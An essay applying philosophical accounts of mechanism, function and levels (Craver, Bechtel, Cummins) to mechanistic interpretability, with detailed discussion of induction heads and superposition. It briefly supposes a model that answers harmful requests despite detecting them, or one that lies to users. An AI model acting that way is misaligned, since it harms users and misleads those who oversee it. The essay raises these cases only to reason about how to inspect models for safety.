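# Functional decomposition of neural networks: assigning functions to parts and assessing them separately

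## Mechanisms, neural networks and the idea of assessing parts separately

Functional decomposition is a way of explaining what a complex system does by dividing it into parts, working out what each part contributes, and showing how those contributions together produce the behaviour of the whole. Physiologists explain the circulation of the blood this way. More recently, researchers have begun to do the same with artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and language models, which learn their abilities from data instead of being programmed line by line. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

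A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for anyone to check, and testers who just observe its outputs learn only about the inputs they tried. If one identifiable part of the model recognised harmful requests, an inspector could examine that part on its own and apply the result to the whole model. Whether trained networks permit this is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what "part" and "function" mean. Philosophers of science have studied both concepts for several decades, mostly with cells and brains in mind.

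### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", where the changes run from a set-up condition to a finishing condition. Entities are the things in the mechanism and activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules that drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the voltage of the second cell. "Regular" means that the sequence always or mostly runs the same way under the same conditions. A function, on this account, is the role that an entity or activity plays in the mechanism. The paper limits its claims to neurobiology and molecular biology and leaves open whether they apply to other sciences, so extending the account to neural networks requires a separate argument.

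Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, uses the letters from Robert Cummins's formula for statements about functions. S is the whole system and ψ (psi) is what it does; X is a part and φ (phi) is what the part does. In the traditional example, S is the circulatory system, which ψs by delivering oxygen and calories to the body's tissues. One X is the heart, which φs by pumping blood. Other Xs are the arteries, which convey the blood, the kidneys, which filter it, and the valves, which keep it moving in the right direction. S's ψ-ing is the phenomenon to be explained, and S is the containing system of each X.

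A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. Craver, borrowing tests from the philosopher William Wimsatt, illustrates this by comparing the circulatory system with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin leaves its volume unchanged, and pouring some out only reduces the volume. Swapping a heart for a kidney stops the delivery of blood, because kidneys do not pump and hearts do not filter. Neural networks are much more like the circulatory system than the gin, so assessing their parts is harder than scoring each one and adding up the scores.

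### Taking a system apart and putting it together again

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) summarises the account of how scientists find mechanisms that Bechtel and Robert Richardson gave in their book *Discovering Complexity*. Decomposition means working out which component tasks the overall activity requires. Localization means producing evidence that some actual component carries out each task. Scientists often begin crudely, by assigning a whole ability to a single place, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Carl Wernicke then distinguished several language-related tasks and placed them in different areas. Later research frequently finds feedback between the components, and scientists then also have to give up the assumption that the components work in a simple one-way sequence.

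Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Explanation* that one can decompose a system by function or by structure. A functional decomposition begins with what the system does and looks for simpler operations that would achieve it. A list of the reactions that break down glucose is an example, even if it omits the enzymes that drive them. A structural decomposition begins with the physical parts. Microscopists, for example, described the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion several years before anyone recognised what the folds were for. Most ways of cutting up a system are useless for explanation, however. A biologist could dice a cell into tiny cubes, but no cube performs an operation that helps to explain anything the cell does. Biologists look instead for "working parts", which do perform such operations. For decades they suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained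 cells, was an artefact of the staining. George Palade had himself argued for that view in 1949. The doubts ended after he identified an operation that takes place there, by showing that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area and become concentrated.

After taking a system apart, researchers still have to explain how its parts and operations work together as an organised whole. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, call reassembling them, at least conceptually, recomposition, and they think it is often the harder task. Pumping, for example, is done by the whole heart, while its valves only open and close. Their main case is the body's daily clock. In fruit flies, a gene called *per* leads to a protein that inhibits the gene some hours later. Biologists found this feedback loop and then many more genes and proteins connected to it,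 but nobody could tell by reasoning alone whether the whole system would keep oscillating or die down. A model in differential equations then showed that the oscillation would continue with biologically plausible values.

Decomposition in this tradition requires only that components be independent enough for an investigator to say what each one does, which Bechtel calls "first-order independence". Other components may still constantly modulate each one. Bechtel's example is a 1991 model of the macaque visual system with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Despite these connections, different regions handle colour, shape and movement. Knowing that a region handles colour explains something about vision, but it isn't enough to predict how the region will behave under every signal its neighbours can send.

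### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed across inputs, while activations are numbers that the network computes anew for each input.

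At every token position, the network carries a vector called the residual stream from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Layers contain attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much the current token should draw on each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

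Some rescaling steps aside, the final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

final vector = initial token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The equation is exact, so in one sense it is a decomposition, but each term depends on the terms before it. A head in layer 20 reads a vector to which everything in layers 1 to 19 has already contributed, so changing an early component changes what the later ones add.

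More fundamentally, the designers' diagram does not settle what the parts are because training determines what each component does. Designers choose the number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error in the network's outputs, and nothing in that procedure reserves one head for grammar and another for arithmetic. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, quoted by the philosopher Rabiza in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), likens the parameters to a compiled program and the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. Someone can have the full specification of a computer without knowing what software is on it. Bechtel describes an early, small-scale example. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built a system of three separate networks plus a fourth that chose among them, and trained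 it to report either the identity or the location of a letter. They did not assign the tasks to particular networks, but through training one network took on location and another identification.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to functional roles, so researchers look for features instead. The word "feature" sometimes means a pattern inside the network and sometimes the property of the input that the pattern tracks, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Here it means the pattern, which is typically a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector extends further along this direction when the tracked property is present.

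A network can hold more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, but a network can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction is a vector of length 1, and the network reads a feature's strength by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's direction. If only the second feature is active, at strength 1, the reading for the first is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. A network that replaces negative numbers with zero correctly reads the first feature as absent. If the second and third are both active at strength 1, each reads as 0.5, half its true value. The scheme works as long as few features are active together. With thousands of dimensions, there is room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, and the errors become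 much smaller. Rabiza recounts work in which researchers at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which was which found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons.

Superposition makes it harder to assess parts separately. In the toy case, the reading of one feature depends on which others are active, so even a correctly identified part has other features mixed into it.

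### Does a trained network count as a mechanism?

Rabiza argues that a neural network is a mechanism because it contains entities (neurons, filters, circuits) that engage in activities, and their organisation produces the network's behaviour. In an image classifier, the set-up condition is a set of weights and an input picture. A fixed series of operations follows, ending when the last layer outputs a probability for each label. Kästner and Crook, who connect this kind of explanation with AI safety, likewise recommend studying AI systems through their functional organisation, as biologists study organisms.

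The best evidence in Rabiza's case is a 2021 experiment by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They sorted neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the weights between them. Detectors for simple stripes at particular angles fed into detectors for rough lines, which fed into detectors for lines and early curves, which fed into detectors for curves. The network had learned this circuit in training. The researchers then took a blank network, set its weights by hand according to their account, and showed both networks the same synthetic images. The handmade curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones. This is a strong form of recomposition, because the researchers built the thing they claimed to have understood. The philosopher Kathleen Creel had written that a map of subcomponents would not help much with units as tiny,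 simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza's answer is to map larger units, such as the curve circuit.

Stricter mechanists object that a neural network is too abstract to be a mechanism. They hold that a full mechanistic explanation specifies every causally relevant part and operation, whereas a neural network is a mathematical specification that leaves out the hardware. The chips that run it perform matrix arithmetic and usually contain no physical nodes corresponding to its neurons.

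Rabiza gives two replies. The first draws on Piccinini and Craver's notion of a mechanism sketch, an explanation that deliberately omits some structural detail. The description of the network still constrains the hardware, since any device that runs the network must be able to take on the required states and distinguish between them. The second is that computing systems are functional mechanisms, whose capacities depend on how their components are organised and not on what they are made of. Piccinini treats even an unbuilt Turing machine this way. It has a tape and a processing device, each with a function, and their organised activity explains the computation. Rabiza leaves open what kind of thing a model ultimately is.

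The replies seem good enough for questions of safety. A claim that a model refuses certain requests is about what the computation does, which rarely depends on the make of chip, though Rabiza allows for exceptions such as a large model made to fit on a phone. But even if a network is a mechanism, its parts may not be separable. The minimal definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports as widely adopted requires only entities whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for the phenomenon. It doesn't require that the parts be separable. The entry adds that localization is a heuristic that scientists sometimes have to abandon, because components can be spread out. *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013) argues that if localization and decomposition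 define mechanistic explanation, then systems neuroscience already contains explanations that do not fit. Either the concept must be broadened to include these explanations, or they are counterexamples to it. If it is broadened, a network can be a mechanism and still have no part that anyone could usefully inspect alone.

### Four conditions for assessing a part separately

Some philosophers have asked for more than the minimal definition does. Stuart Glennan required that one could in principle take a part out of its mechanism and study its properties in another context. James Woodward required that one could change one component's behaviour without disturbing the rules that govern the others. These are demands on explanations, and a safety inspection needs something slightly different, namely a licence to move from a finding about the part to a claim about the whole. As a working criterion,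 a component is separately assessable when it meets four conditions:

1. An investigator can pick it out, that is, say which weights or activations belong to it and find it again.
2. The investigator can state its contribution at its boundary: given such and such incoming activations, it produces such and such outgoing ones.
3. That statement holds over all the inputs that the safety claim covers.
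4. The claim about the whole model follows from the statements about the parts together with a description of their organisation.

Suppose the imagined component that recognises harmful requests is a direction in the residual stream. It can count as a part even if it is spread over thousands of neurons, provided researchers can specify and recover it. The boundary statement might be that activation along this direction rises when the text asks for help with a serious crime. If researchers established this only with plain requests in English, it may not hold for the same requests in Welsh or inside a short story. A claim that the model refuses harmful requests covers those cases too.

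A part studied in isolation may behave differently than it does in the whole system. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe an experiment in which biologists dispersed clock neurons from a mammal's brain in a culture dish and found periods ranging from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. In the intact animal, signals between the neurons synchronise them, and the animal keeps a rhythm close to 24 hours. The statement "this neuron has a period of 26 hours" was therefore true only in the dish. A statement of how the neuron responds to signals from its neighbours could be true in both settings, which is why the boundary statement has to describe a response to inputs rather than a fixed behaviour. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, examines how far biochemists can justifiably assume that knowledge of isolated parts will explain how the whole pathway behaves.

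A system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. A heart can pump badly although every valve and chamber works, because the timing between them is off. Similarly, a model with a flawless detector of harmful requests may still answer them. It refuses only if later layers act on the detector's signal and no other route through the network produces the answer anyway. Testing the detector alone would not check either condition, because both depend on how the parts are organised.

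Cammarata and colleagues identified the neurons in InceptionV1's curve circuit and described what each family passed to the next well enough to rebuild the circuit by hand. They compared the original and rebuilt networks on synthetic images, so the comparison supports their account for images of that kind and is weaker evidence about photographs in general. Their account covers curve detection, which is only one step towards a label. Explaining how InceptionV1 classifies a given picture would also require an account of what the later layers do with curves.

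## How a part gets its function from the system that contains it

On the standard account of role functions, a part has a function only relative to something that a larger system can do. Cummins (1975) set out this account in *Functional Analysis*, and Craver later tied it to mechanisms. For example, a curve detector's contribution to the label InceptionV1 outputs depends on what the later layers do with curves.

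### Function as a contribution to a capacity

Most earlier philosophers assumed that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there, so "the heart's function is to circulate the blood" would explain why vertebrates have hearts. Carl Hempel pointed out in 1959 that an artificial pump can also circulate blood, so we can't deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates. Ernest Nagel replied that real organisms do seem to need the parts in question, as green plants need chlorophyll for photosynthesis. Cummins gave his own left kidney as a counterexample. Its function is to remove waste from his blood, yet he could do without it as long as the right one worked.

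He concluded that philosophers had misidentified what functions explain. A part's function helps explain what the system containing it can do. The heart's pumping, for example, explains how blood circulates, regardless of why vertebrates have hearts. Scientists explain some capacities by bringing them under a general law. A cork released under water rises because it weighs less than the water it displaces, which is an instance of Archimedes' principle. They explain other capacities by analysis, breaking each into simpler ones and showing how these, exercised in an organised way, amount to the original. An assembly line can turn out its product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is the one that helps explain the line's output.

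The definition makes this explicit. Let A be an analytic account of how a system S is able to ψ. Relative to A, a part X functions as a φ in S if and only if:

1. X is capable of φ-ing in S; and
2. A explains S's capacity to ψ appropriately and adequately, in part by citing X's capacity to φ.

The usual physiological account of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste relies on the heart's ability to pump, so relative to that account the heart functions as a pump. People rarely mention the account because everyone knows which one is meant. Cummins thinks "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because no account in common use relies on the noise.

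He then invented one that does. Every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a characteristic "circulatory noise", and the heart's ability to beat at different rates explains why the noise comes in different tempos. All of this is presumably true, but it is hardly worth calling a functional analysis. Cummins gives three marks of an interesting one:

- The parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain.
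- They are different in type from that capacity.
- The explanation attributes a relatively complex organisation to the parts.

The circulatory noise meets none of these criteria well, because it is only the sum of smaller noises. Automata theory is at the other extreme. It shows how a machine that can only store ones and zeros might solve logic problems if its organisation is intricate enough. Cummins accepted that no sharp line separates interesting analyses from trivial ones, and that talk of functions makes less sense as organisation matters less. A trained transformer is near the automata end, because its basic operations are little more than multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions, but their organisation lets the whole system translate French.

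### What makes a system organised

Craver objects that these marks are only symptoms of a good explanation. Cummins does not say what makes one capacity less sophisticated than another or different in type. By "organised" he means only that a program or flow chart could describe the arrangement. For Craver, a statement about a part's role is only as precise as the account of organisation behind it. Box-and-arrow diagrams are often too sketchy to show how anything in the actual system might fill the boxes. Craver therefore restricts S to mechanisms and looks for what is distinctive about their organisation.

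His starting point is the opposite case, in which the whole really is nothing but the sum of its parts. According to Wimsatt, a property of the whole is a mere aggregate of the parts' properties when it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for one another.
2. Adding or removing parts changes it at most in amount.
3. It stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and puts it back together.
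4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in any way that affects it.

The volume of Craver's glass of gin meets all four, since spoonfuls of gin are interchangeable and do not affect one another. The circulatory system's delivery of oxygen meets none of them. Hearts and kidneys are not interchangeable, removing the heart stops the circulation, and cutting the vessels apart and rejoining them at random would kill the patient. The parts also constantly affect one another. For example, valves stop the blood that the heart has just expelled from flowing back. Wimsatt noted that scientists often discover how a mechanism is organised by disrupting it in these ways. Interpretability researchers do the same when they remove a component from a network and see what changes.

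Failing the four conditions shows that a system is organised, but not how. Craver explains how in terms of active, spatial and temporal organisation. Active organisation is a matter of which parts act on which others, how much and how often, and it depends on spatial organisation. The heart, for example, is the right size for the large vessels it joins, its shape lets it work like a bellows, and it sits between the veins that bring blood in and the arteries that take it away. Timing matters just as much, because blood goes from the heart to the lungs and back to the heart before it goes to the rest of the body, and changing that order would ruin the mechanism. A full description of a part's role includes its place in all three kinds of organisation. Investigators can also use these facts to reject a proposed role, because a part that is in the wrong place or acts too slowly cannot fill it.

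The residual stream of a transformer resembles the gin in that its final vector is a plain sum, but later terms depend on earlier ones, so reordering the layers would change the terms themselves. The order of the layers corresponds to timing. The closest thing to spatial fit is a match between the directions one component writes in and the directions a later component reads from.

### Three ways to describe what a part does

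Craver lists four things that one might say the heart does:

- It distributes oxygen and calories to the body.
- It pumps blood through the circulatory system.
- It expels blood.
- It contracts.

Contracting is the only one of the four activities that the heart does by itself. To expel blood, it needs blood to be present. The blood circulates only if the veins and arteries are arranged correctly, and delivers oxygen only if it contains some. A description is contextual to the extent that it mentions things outside the part, so "distributes oxygen and calories" is the most contextual of the four descriptions.

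"The heart contracts" is an isolated description. It draws an imaginary line around the part and includes only what crosses that line at a limited number of interfaces, such as the openings where the heart meets the great vessels. This always involves some idealisation, and Craver admits that he ignores many connections between the heart and the rest of the body that affect its contraction. A constitutive description covers what happens inside the line, explaining how the organised contractions of the heart's muscles make up the contraction of the whole heart.

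Having one of these descriptions does not provide the other two. A person can know that spark plugs produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine, or know that the kidneys clean the blood without knowing what a kidney does to the fluid that passes through it. An isolated description also does not specify the inner workings, since a motorised pump can have much the same inputs and outputs as a heart, which uses muscle. Craver counts an activity as fully integrated into a mechanism only when investigators have all three descriptions and have fitted them together. He regards them as perspectives on a single activity and not as levels in nature, but this does not settle whether the levels themselves are less real.

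### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates the effects with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads form in training, a model gets much better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it has appeared in the text. The model gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" has so far always come before "Dursley".

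Their definition amounts to an isolated description. When the input is a sequence of random tokens that repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the output (copying). The tokens are random so that nothing the model has learned about English can help. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, turn prefix matching into a number. They feed the model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, and then the same tokens again, r′₁ to r′₅₀, and compute

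induction score = sum over i from 1 to 50 of the attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and rescale it to between 0 and 1. A head scores close to 1 if, at each repeated token, it puts nearly all of its attention on the token that followed that token's first occurrence.

The constitutive description depends on how attention works. An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and another, called a key, at each position it could attend to. It attends most to positions whose keys match the query and copies information from them to the current position. Suppose the text reads A, B, and later A again. Initially, B's position holds no information about A, so a single head cannot connect B with the second A. A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves this by adding to every position a record of the token before it. B's position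 now carries the information "preceded by A". The induction head's query at the second A matches the key at B's position, and the head copies B's identity to the second A's position. A small transformer is enough for this. The one in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) has two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers.

In the language model GPT-2, however, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism. In this mechanism, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and records their position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms produce the same prefix matching and copying, so a test on random tokens would not show which one a model uses.

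Strictly speaking, an induction head cannot attend to "the token after the last A" by itself, because it relies on what the previous-token head has written. A heart likewise cannot expel blood by itself. In isolation, the induction head can be described only as finding positions whose keys match its query and copying tokens from them. One can also treat the two heads as a single part, which continues repeated sequences by itself and has the previous-token head as one of its components.

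*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) shows experimentally that an induction head's behaviour depends on other heads. The researchers used sequences in which the right successor of a token depended on a wider hidden context. When they set the outputs of what they call context-matching heads to zero, the induction heads became less accurate at attending to successors from the right contexts, even though the induction heads themselves were unchanged. A high score on random tokens therefore measures what a head does with the inputs it receives on those tokens. Predicting its behaviour on other text requires knowing what inputs the rest of the network will supply.

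### How the induction head's role changed

Researchers have found it much harder to determine what induction heads contribute to the whole model than what the heads do. Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical items, might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The team measured it by how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on, comparing the loss, a standard measure of prediction error, at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

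They had several kinds of evidence, drawn from 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two steps. The researchers then altered the architecture so that every head could blend each position's key with the one before it:

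new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. This blend can do the job of the previous-token head, and one-layer models that used it also showed the improvement. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the tests on random tokens and also did something more abstract. When a text repeated an English sentence in French and German, one of these heads attended to the corresponding words.

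Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, because they had no ablations of their full-scale models and other mechanisms might have formed during the same period. They also noted that many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete another. They chose the loss measure because it was more general, and expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

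Yin and Steinhardt tested both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. They identified function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled example answers and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The two kinds of head are easy to confuse. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, the heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the example answers, much as induction heads might, but several of them did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

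In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function-vector scores. But the scores were correlated, and the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt did this without adjusting for the overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still substantially reduced accuracy. On the loss measure, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters,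 though the gap narrowed as models grew.

The isolated description still holds. Induction heads match prefixes and copy, and Yin and Steinhardt used that behaviour to find them. The contextual description had to change, mostly because "in-context learning" had referred to two different capacities. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for their disagreement with earlier work. In Cummins's terms, researchers had established a role relative to one capacity ψ and assumed that it held for another.

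Even few-shot learning is too broad a ψ. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that involve recognising a pattern. Silencing the model's induction heads lowered performance on examples of the pattern about as much as silencing certain late-layer neurons that promote repetition. The researchers hypothesise that the heads detect the pattern and then activate these neurons, which would give the heads a real role in at least some few-shot tasks.

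Another possibility is that induction heads matter mainly during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while none of the final induction heads had once been function-vector heads. They conjectured that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, challenged this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. Whenever an induction head could have predicted the next token, they left that token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads than a model trained in the usual way, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower.

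It also did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all the tasks that showed a clear difference and whose answer appears in the prompt. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo", its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, its accuracy was 22.1 per cent, against 15.1 for the ordinary model. It still developed function-vector heads. The main results come from one training run per condition, and some induction heads remained, which could still have helped the function-vector heads develop. But a model can evidently learn tasks of this kind without many strong induction heads suddenly appearing.

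A part's role can also change when S changes and ψ stays the same. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard transformer with two others of the same effective depth. One was built by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the other runs one block of layers twice on each pass. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in these two models than in the standard one, although function-vector heads remained important. The role of induction heads should therefore be measured separately in each architecture.

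### Choosing what to explain

Cummins expected functions to vary in this way. If a worker's assembly line makes several products, an ability that is irrelevant to one product may be the worker's function with respect to another. Critics reply that almost anything can then have a function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a piece of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt seems to have a function relative to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid. Ruth Millikan made a similar complaint about the noise of the heart, which doctors can listen to but biologists do not call its function.

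On Cummins's view, nothing objective separates a part's genuine functions from its other effects. Researchers choose which capacities to explain, and their analyses are more or less interesting. The dirt example does poorly on his three criteria, because blocking a flow is neither simpler than controlling it nor very different in type. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some find this restriction vague. Theories that tie function to past selection distinguish functions from other effects more sharply, but they require a part to have a suitable history.

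Craver accepts that roles depend on perspective but denies that this is a weakness. He argues that the claim that the heart is for making noises seems absurd only until someone supplies a mechanism to which the noises contribute, such as a doctor's diagnosis or perhaps the development of hearing in a fetus. Other explanations depend on perspective too, since anyone who explains how the heart contracts, or why a particular man developed heart disease, has also chosen what to explain and what to take for granted. Craver does not require the chosen ψ to be good for the organism, because heart disease also has mechanisms whose parts have roles. For the same reason, a researcher could assign a component a role in a model's lying to users without suggesting that anyone wanted the model to lie. Craver warns, however, that interests can bias the choice of ψ, and he mentions "obesity genes and humor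 centers" as the sort of claim to scrutinize.

The results on induction heads support his defence. Yin and Steinhardt could choose whether to study few-shot accuracy or the loss on later tokens, but how much the heads contributed to each was a matter of fact. In the same models, the heads contributed little to few-shot accuracy and a great deal to the loss on later tokens. Craver's defence does not provide a way to tell which ψ matters, so a safety claim has to specify the behaviour in question and how to measure it. An inspector who read only the few-shot results might conclude that induction heads in large models are unimportant, yet they would be among the first components to examine if she wanted to know whether a model would repeat a password from earlier in a conversation.

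## Levels of mechanism and what they correspond to in a network

On Craver's account, a part has a level only relative to some activity of the whole, although researchers often call parts of a network low-level or high-level as if each part's level were fixed. In *Levels* (2015), Craver says that the φ-ing of a part X is at a lower level than the ψ-ing of the whole S if and only if X's φ-ing is a component in S's ψ-ing. To be a component, X's activity must take place within S's activity and contribute to it.

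Craver's main example is a rat learning its way through a maze. The top level is the rat's whole spatial memory system at work. One component is the activity of the hippocampus, a brain region that seems to form a map of the maze. The hippocampus can do this partly because connections between its cells grow stronger, a process called long-term potentiation. NMDA receptors, molecules on the cells, contribute to that process by opening. Craver calls the top activity the "topping-off" activity, and everything lower down has to be relevant to it.

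Craver identifies levels of mechanism by starting from an activity, such as a championship pool team's victory. A shot by Eric, one of the players, contributes to the victory, and the contraction of his arm muscles contributes to the shot, so the contraction is a component of the victory, two levels down. His hair contributes to neither the shot nor the victory, so it has no place in the hierarchy. Containment alone would wrongly count his hair as part of the team, because the hair is part of Eric and Eric is part of the team.

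Levels of mechanism apply only within a single mechanism. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampal activities it contributes to, but it is neither above nor below a kidney. Craver thinks being at the same level means only that two things are components of one mechanism and neither is a component of the other.

Craver also denies that activities at different levels cause one another. The opening of the receptors is part of potentiation, much as speaking the first half of a sentence is part of speaking the whole sentence. He accepts that the opening causes potentiation if "potentiation" means the strengthened connection at the end. If it means the whole process, the opening is one of its stages and can't also be its cause.

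### Size, Marr's levels and layers

In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies, and assigned sciences to each. In a scheme like this, two things of the same kind or size are at the same level wherever they are. Such general definitions have not won wide acceptance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology*, and philosophers have recently proposed more local accounts. Craver's levels correlate with size, because a part can't be larger than the whole that contains it, but size doesn't define them. Two attention heads with the same number of weights may have no mechanism in common.

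The neuroscientist David Marr meant something else again. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, Marr thought that a full understanding of an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis:

- The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the problem and the procedure it follows.
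- The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure.

Craver points out that Marr's three levels all describe the same system as a whole. An algorithm is not part of a computation in the way that a receptor is part of a synapse. One algorithm can carry out different computations in different settings. For example, subtraction performs division when the numbers are logarithms, because log(a/b) = log a − log b. Conversely, a transformer can perform one computation, continuing a repeated sequence, by either of the two algorithms described earlier. Marr's questions apply to a single attention head as well as to a whole model, so a component at one mechanistic level can be described at all three of his levels.

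For a language model, the algorithmic level is the hardest of the three to describe. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the hardware and chose the training objective, but can't predict many of the model's abilities.

Craver would call a network's layers levels of processing, which differ from both other kinds of level. They are like the stages by which visual information passes from the retina to a relay in the thalamus and on to the visual cortex. Layer 3 of a transformer affects layer 20 but is not part of it, though both are parts of the model. It is easy to confuse earlier causes with parts in a network such as InceptionV1, where people say that curve detectors are "built from" line detectors in earlier layers. "Curve detection" is ambiguous in the same way as "potentiation". The line detectors are among its causes if it means the final activation of a curve neuron, but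 they are components in it if it means the whole process that begins with the pixels.

### A candidate hierarchy for a language model

From the bottom up, a natural hierarchy for a language model might run as follows:

1. pieces of weight matrices
2. features or attention heads
3. circuits
4. a behaviour of the model
5. an agent that combines the model with tools, such as a command line

This is a list of types, like Oppenheim and Putnam's, whereas Craver's definition applies to particular activities in particular systems. The induction head can be used to test each step.

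An induction head uses one matrix to produce its queries and another to produce its keys. Weights are fixed numbers, so the candidate component is an operation that uses them. For example, one piece of the key matrix might add a matching pattern to the key when the incoming vector carries the record "preceded by A". If the head's matching depends on this operation, the operation is a component of the matching. If the head also matches words across translations, a piece of its weights that helped only with translation would be inside the head without being a component of its copying. Some proposed weight pieces span several heads, so they would not be at a level below any single head.

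The step from weights to features fails. A feature is a direction, and what it "does" on a given input is to be active to some degree. The weights that write the feature into the residual stream cause this activation but are not parts of it. Its parts, if it has any, are the activations of individual neurons. For a feature in an MLP layer with direction (d₁, …, dₙ) and neuron activations a₁ to aₙ, the reading is

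reading = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

The neurons' contributions add up, so the reading is closer to an aggregate, like the volume of the gin, than to the activity of a mechanism. Features and heads also fit awkwardly on the same level, because a head is a working part and a feature is a state that heads can read and write.

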